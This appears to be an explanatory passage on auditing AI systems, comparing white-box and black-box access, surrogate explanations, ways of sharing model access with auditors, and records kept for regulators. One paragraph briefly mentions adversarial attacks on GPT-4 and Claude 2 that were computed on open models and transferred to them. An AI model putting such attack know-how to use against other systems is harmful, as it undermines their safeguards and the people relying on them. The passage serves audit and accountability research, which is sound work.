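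The case for white-box access is strongest for attacks, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. Gradients show how to change each pixel to make failure more likely, while a black-box search has to estimate this from many queries. For language models, Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks are competitive. Researchers produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on open models and then transferring them. This shows that gradients are valuable, but also that an auditor can sometimes use another model's gradients instead.

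They also expect white-box tools to produce more accurate explanations, but acknowledge that the tools are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models is an unsolved problem. An auditor of the watermark network who had only the weights could still wrongly report "war train". The training data might help more, because an auditor who counted the watermarks would find them on 90% of the war trains and 10% of the others, and would know what to test next.

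*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access gives evidence about the specific system under audit, works with any architecture, and carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access. According to the paper, the results are also guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this holds only if the auditor queries the same system as ordinary users and the developer does not treat the auditor's queries differently.

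The two positions are compatible, since neither paper describes queries as worthless or as sufficient for every purpose. The later paper leaves open when auditors need stronger access and how to standardise audits at each level. The access they need depends partly on the claim they want to support. One pair of applications that differ only in gender and get different answers proves that gender can matter, and queries are enough to find such a pair. Auditors need more than queries to show that gender never matters or to explain why it does. Casper and colleagues also want every audit report to state what access the auditors had, which would allow readers to judge such claims.

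Developers' main concern is that models or trade secrets could leak. In 2021, Google told the European Union that methods such as input–output testing would always verify a system's performance better than access to source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. They describe ways to give access without handing over the weights:

- Auditors could run white-box tools through a programming interface on the developer's servers. In one version, they develop their tests on a mock model and the developer runs them on the real one.
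- Auditors could work on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites in this way.
- Contracts and laws could punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing.

The first option still needs research. Some combinations of internal values, such as products of weights and activations, might let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so someone would have to settle disputes about individual requests.

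Casper and colleagues reported in January 2024 that, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading proprietary models had relied on queries and limited documentation. Demands for explanation already went further. People harmed by an automated decision in the European Union may have a right to an explanation, and NIST, the US standards institute, asks in a report that explanations accurately reflect the system's process. A surrogate with 90% fidelity does not meet that standard for the watermark network.

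Stan and colleagues suggest which records a company should keep for regulators, including the rules behind each decision, reports of violated constraints, and the versions of the model and the knowledge in use. For a surrogate, such a record documents the path through the surrogate rather than the network. The version matters because a surrogate fitted to an earlier version of a network may no longer match the current one. Only a minority of the 273 studies that Stan and colleagues reviewed made an explicit connection to policy or risk controls.
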